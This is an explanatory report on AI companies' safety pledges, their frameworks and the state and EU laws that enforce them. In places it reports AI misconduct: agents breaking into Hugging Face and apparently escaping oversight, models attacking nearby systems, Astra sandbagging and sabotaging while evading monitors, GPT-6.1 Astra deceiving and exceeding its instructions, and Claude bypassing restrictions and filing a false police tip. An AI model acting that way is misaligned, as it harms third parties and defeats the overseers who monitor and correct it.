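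In the meantime, xAI released a major new model, Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the lack of reports with Musk's warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, which also included a pledge to publicly report models' capabilities and limitations.

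The delay mattered because a safety framework is meant to determine what a company does before it releases a model, and xAI released Grok 4 without a finished one. The company got some bad press, but the pledge carried no penalty for missing the deadline. The watchdog that noticed this had no power over xAI, and the governments that had accepted the pledge don't appear to have responded.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

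Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described this in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* as an apparent violation of the promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

Google replied that the release was experimental. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the report, called a model card, once the model was generally available. It instead published a short one in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained little detail.

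Google's critics could point out that the White House text required reports for "all new significant model public releases", with no exception for experimental ones, and that the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the text didn't set a date for the report, so Google could argue that it had missed only a deadline its critics had set.

Google's defense is weak as a general rule because the company decides which releases are experimental and could leave that label on a popular model for months. Still, the harm was probably small, since Google did publish a report and there is no sign that it had skipped the tests. The case is better evidence that the promise was badly written than that the release was dangerous.

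A similar dispute arose in 2026 over an update to Google's Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. Model Republic reports that Google first pointed to evaluations of an earlier model, then added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations". A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on it.

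### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made its best-known safety promise to the public, not to a government. On July 5, 2023, about two weeks before the White House announcement, it created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date".

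The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

The promise contains a number, which makes it look precise, but it is hard to test. The 20% applied to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies' computing power has grown very quickly since. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units at the time and its total then doubled every year. Setting aside 20 units would have kept the promise literally, but the team's share of the total would have shrunk each year:

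| | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Set aside | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the computing power in the third and fourth years, in which case it hadn't strictly broken the promise when the team dissolved after ten months. And it could count other safety research toward the total. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would show whether it kept the promise.

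The accounts from Leike and Fortune's sources are fairly good evidence that the team got much less computing power than it expected. Former employees may have had grievances, but several people gave consistent accounts, and OpenAI could have refuted them with a single number. An outsider could never have discovered the shortfall, since only OpenAI knows how it divides its computing power.

### Whether the pledges still count

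Neither set of pledges ever had legal force of its own. Both probably still stand as promises in late 2026, although nobody in government seems to be tracking them.

The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments. The official texts are now in an archive of the Biden White House website, which carries a notice that it is "frozen in time".

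Companies could argue that newer laws have replaced some of the commitments. California now requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which covers part of what they promised the White House. The law doesn't require them to reward outsiders who find flaws, so that promise should still apply even if the companies' argument is accepted.

The Seoul commitments have no end date. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) stated that the company "remains committed" to its promises from the earlier summits. For companies covered by California's law, the pledge to publish a framework now matters less than the legal duty to have one. The framework that xAI (2025) issued that December states in its second paragraph that it complies with the California law. For signers not covered by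 such laws, the Seoul pledge may still be the only reason to publish a framework, and several of them have not published one.

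## AI companies' own safety frameworks: steps kept, missed and rewritten

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but each could decide what its own would contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written some of the most detailed ones. In 2026, OpenAI faced the strictest rule in its framework for the first time, and Anthropic dropped the best-known rule in its own.

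### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the parts that most frameworks share. It covers only "severe harm", which means killing or seriously injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

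Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can carry out attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

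A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do so from inside the laboratory.

OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed a threshold by running automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, since a real attacker might find a way around the refusals. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

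Staff then write one report on what the model can do and, if it has crossed a threshold, another on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

These thresholds are much less precise than a standard for toys. It isn't clear how many systems count as "many", or when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI acknowledges that the decision involves "holistic judgment". Such judgment is probably unavoidable for now, but outsiders would struggle to show that the company got it wrong.

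Other companies use different names for similar parts. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Anthropic linked its thresholds to numbered "AI Safety Levels", each with its own requirements for security and preventing misuse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, says these requirements were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level.

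### Who decides, who sees the evidence and who can change the rules

The three companies give similar answers to these questions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a model is safe enough | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | An internal governance body |
| Which outsiders see the evidence | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Outside reviewers of its risk reports, in some cases | Governments, if a model poses a serious risk that Google hasn't controlled |
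| Who approves amendments | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the same group | The board, after consulting the trust that elects most of its members | Google, after periodic reviews |

OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms. They can also make decisions without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". The checks on these leaders are real, but all of them are inside the company. A board committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. Employees can request a summary of the test results and report suspected violations.

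Outsiders mostly see what a company chooses to show them. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for each major release, redacted where it thinks necessary. It will have outside testers assess a model's capabilities "when available and feasible". Anthropic went a little further in February 2026 by requiring outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions (Kim, 2026, *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul*). But the company still decides what to do about the reviewers' findings.

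In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach, including the practices that go beyond the law.

### Anthropic's change to its security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on May 14, 2025. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under its third safety level. That level requires protection against people who might steal the model's weights. Version 2.2 narrowed the requirement by excluding "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights.

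Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that Anthropic had lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. The timing does look bad, but the change itself is easier to defend. It is very hard to stop a skilled employee who already has access, and Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having concluded that the model needed it. The change would have been more convincing six months earlier, when no release depended on it.

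### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework includes a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

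OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can do less good once a rival has made the same dangerous ability available to everyone. If terrorists can get instructions from another company's model, refusing to provide them protects few people. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report from the day of the change, attributed the decision to growing pressure to release models quickly and noted that critics had already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards.

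The conditions are stricter than the headlines suggested, but OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival may require very little. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of dangerous requests and a reckless rival's stopped 5%, OpenAI could cut its own rate to 10% and still keep that promise. Only the condition about overall risk would then prevent the cut, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

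OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. Google DeepMind has a looser one. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company's adoption of the measures described may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy contained a stronger promise. Its safety levels required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

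On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0, which drops that promise. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), a critical commentary, explains that Anthropic will now pause only if its own leaders find, roughly, that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public roadmap of safety goals.

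Anthropic argued in the policy that one developer pausing while others continued without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it made the change because of competition and the lack of effective regulation. These reasons are plausible, because if the most careful company stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from less careful companies.

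Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had presented the promise as binding. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong explaining the new policy, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses passing the sirens. The post itself had conceded that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was replacing hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable. He also credited the earlier versions with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

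A company amends its framework, rather than breaking it, if it changes the text before doing something the old text prohibited. Anthropic's February change seems to have been an amendment, because there is no public evidence that it was then training a model that the old policy would have required it to stop training. Anthropic also announced the change and gave its reasons. Leaving the old policy in place would have misled people more if Anthropic no longer expected to follow it.

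For anyone who relied on the promise, though, an amendment can be as bad as a breach. A promise to pause matters only when pausing hurts the company, and competition is a large part of why it hurts. If competition is also enough reason to drop the promise, the promise was never likely to hold a company back in those cases. Companies could reduce this problem by giving notice. For example, an amendment that loosens a rule could take effect after three months and exclude any model already in training.

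### What OpenAI's framework required at the Critical level

Under its own framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

The rule became relevant in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Soon afterward, OpenAI found that a different model, Astra, might be even more capable.

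| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
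| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited group of organizations |

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra tasks remained paused, while some training and testing continued in environments that met the new requirements.

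Whether this complied with the rule depends partly on when the rule took effect. If it applied only from September 1, when OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, the company had its new safeguards in place by then. That reading suits OpenAI, which chooses the date of the rating. It also fits poorly with another passage of the framework, which requires extra safeguards during development as well for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level.

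If the rule applied from August 7, OpenAI needed to have specified a Critical standard by that day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back larger training runs while it "established higher bars" for their safety and security, which suggests that it was still working out the standard while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI could argue that the standard was the list of stricter controls in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent.

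OpenAI probably kept to the purpose of its rule better than to its wording. It stopped the work it considered most dangerous and resumed it only after tightening security. A strict reader could still take "halt further development" to include the smaller runs. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes the framework as requiring "safeguards even for internal deployment", which is milder than the original text.

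OpenAI had expected to finish updating the framework first, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewriting was under way. On September 28, weeks after the release, the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. This wasn't clearly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation and not a promise. But it judged its first Critical model using a framework whose example safeguards were written for High models.

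The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a gap in the framework's coverage. For models below the Critical level, most of its safeguards apply to release or large-scale internal use, but the break-in happened during an internal test. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

### How good the evidence for releasing Astra was

Strong evidence supports Astra's Critical rating. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI gave Astra that rating despite having a commercial reason to choose a lower one.

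The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, but OpenAI has other protections, such as software that checks conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

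OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behavior behind the break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby, so they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about. On September 9 it added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

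OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI also listed awareness of evaluations among the limitations of its results. Good test results mean less if the product can recognize the test, as Volkswagen's cars could. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, since a company that wanted only to reassure people would have left it out.

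Outside evidence came later, on December 1, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and the institute thought this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both. The result is good confirmation of the rating, but it can't show whether the safeguards work, because the institute tested the models with the safeguards off.

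OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, describes much the same approach as for GPT-6 Astra, with isolated environments during research, both tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. If the controls developed in August count as a Critical standard, the rule no longer required OpenAI to halt development of later models, only to apply adequate safeguards to them.

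The delays suggest that the framework had some effect. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and it slowed its training while racing competitors. Days earlier, Anthropic had maintained that its safeguards were strong enough to keep up its pace, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and was preparing to go public, so it might have slowed down even without the framework.

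### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

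This is the best public example of a safety test stopping a major release. The model was nearly ready to sell, and competitors were releasing new models every few weeks, but OpenAI gave it up because of problems with its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend.

It is less clear that the published framework required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework lists minimal signs of deception among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a dangerous model is safe, but it sets no limit on deception. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, an outsider would have struggled to point to a broken rule. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, since customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

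The decision does show that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a product that fell short of an internal standard, at least while regulators and the press were watching closely. If OpenAI published that standard, outsiders could check whether the company applied it to GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

### What companies and outsiders found in 2026

Some of the clearest evidence of weakness comes from the companies' own disclosures. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude, its AI model, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

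In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's main models, so a framework built around thresholds for catastrophic capabilities would give it relatively little attention. It still misled a police force with a false tip, and Anthropic took two months to notice. That delay is more worrying, because the company could also be slow to notice something worse. Anthropic did publish the incident, which counts in its favor. A company that kept quiet would look safer in any comparison based on public disclosures.

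OpenAI had similar trouble monitoring its own systems. In August it admitted that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. In October the outside evaluator METR reported further gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents that summer. OpenAI had allowed METR's review, which few companies do, and has since extended its monitoring.

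The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. The company's framework commits leaders to providing the resources to carry it out but doesn't require a team of any particular size, so even a large cut might not have violated it.

On October 9, the day of Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

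The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. Employees can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more harshly against its critics. Under its framework, OpenAI relies on employees to report violations, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's authorized representatives, and outside evaluators need staff who will talk to them frankly. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, some employees will now be more careful about what they tell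 METR.

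## Laws and lawsuits that hold AI companies to their statements

Until 2026, an American AI company that broke its own safety framework mostly risked bad press. Such a company can now face a state penalty, a deception case or, once it sells shares to the public, a lawsuit from its investors.

| Route | What makes the promise binding | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Framework law, such as California's SB 53 | The company must publish a safety framework and follow it | The state's attorney general |
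| Deception law | The company told the public something false or misleading that mattered | The FTC, state attorneys general and sometimes consumers |
| Securities law | The company told investors something false or misleading that mattered | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors |

Suppose a company promises to have outsiders test every model before release, then skips the tests. Under a framework law, skipping them is a violation, and no one has to show that the promise mattered to customers. A deception case requires showing that the promise was likely to mislead its audience. Investors who sue usually have to show that they bought shares and lost money.

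### What companies must publish under SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

The law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers covered by the law must still publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents and be honest about catastrophic risks.

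A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

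Each large developer must write, publish, implement, and comply with a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or require any particular safeguard. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" the companies to choose the rules.

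A company can also change its rules. It must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change. So the public may learn that a company has loosened a rule up to a month after it does so.

The law is stricter about new models. By the day of release, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. If SB 53 had applied in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to be covered, Google probably couldn't have excused its late report by calling the release experimental. The only relevant exception is for models shared mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them, and Google had let the general public use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

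Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, which probably makes companies more candid but prevents outsiders from comparing what a company tells the state with what it tells the public.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't have to be reported

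A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured
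- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials concluded that the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Newsom should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

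Officials could have argued about whether the episode was the fourth kind of event, since OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive their overseers. They would still have had to show that the episode revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A reporting rule that depends on deaths or enormous losses will exclude most near misses, which are the incidents regulators can learn from before anyone is hurt. In August, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to toughen the law, which the company had once opposed.

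### What protection employees have

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

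If an employee sues and shows that her reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A company that would have dismissed her for her attitude alone would need good records to meet this demanding standard.

The protection in this part of SB 53 depends on whom the employee tells. The law names the attorney general, federal authorities, her superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. Whatever the facts of that case, an employee who takes a concern to METR can't count on this protection.

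### False statements, penalties and checking

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike Section 5, the ban doesn't depend on a consumer's choice, so it could cover a false assurance given only to a government. But it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, and Section 5 does not.

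The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The smallest company in the "large" category has annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so a single maximum penalty would be less than a day's revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the law doesn't specify how to count them. A company that skips a promised test on one model for three months might have committed one violation or many.

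SB 53 requires no audit and gives no official the job of inspecting models, so nobody routinely checks compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

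*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, takes a more favorable view of the law. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, since companies know far more about their models than officials do. It also acknowledges that California needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. (One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.) The first public evidence should come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must start publishing yearly summaries of the incident and whistleblower reports they have reviewed.

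### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Hochul had objected that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

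New York's amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, copies almost word for word California's central requirement that large developers write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. It also uses the same revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

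New York went further than California on oversight. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and enforce some provisions, while the attorney general can enforce others, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department can also write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that large developers must pay fees and renew disclosure statements every two years, but that lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

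A specialist office with its own income could matter more than the size of the fine. California's attorney general also has to pursue polluters, landlords and scammers, and must weigh a missing line in a model report against those cases. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

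### The EU's code and its self-assessment rules

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The strictest apply to makers of models that pose "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk.

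The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires signatories to have a safety framework and to send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each covered model. Every signatory must examine four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company still sets its own levels of acceptable risk.

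The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with €20 billion in revenue is €600 million. Giving the AI Office misleading information can also lead to a fine. No company appears to have been fined in the first four months, which is too short a time to judge the office's record.

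A separate part of the AI Act extends CE marking to "high-risk" AI systems. Many of these, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, can be assessed by their own makers, while some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. So there is no record yet of how often makers' declarations under these rules are true.

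### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company did this as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

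The framework called for special safeguards on such models, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence, so it had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment.

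Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had helped sponsor SB 53, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. The Midas Project's argument is stronger because it holds even if OpenAI's reading is correct. A company that explains its rule only when it publishes the model can choose an interpretation under which the model complies.

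The September allegation depended less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets the newer laws. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for the same four risks as in the EU code and assigning it a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

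OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its *Preparedness Framework*. But the framework has no category for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face break-in had just illustrated.

OpenAI could point to the tests of Astra's behavior that it did publish, including those based on the break-in. Those tests are probably more useful to a reader than a tier number. But if OpenAI assigned the tiers and left them out, it does not seem to have published a proper summary of its results. If it never assigned them, it didn't follow its framework. An outsider can check this by comparing two public documents, as Connolly did with privacy policies and the Safe Harbor register.

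Neither allegation has led to a finding. In February, the attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, the office doesn't appear to have sought penalties under SB 53 from any company.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta instead sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco under older laws. His office had opened a formal investigation of the break-in and served a subpoena in late September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

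The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other statute covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. Lawyers more often use nuisance law against things like pollution.

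Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, even though it knew its safeguards were too weak. The company allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

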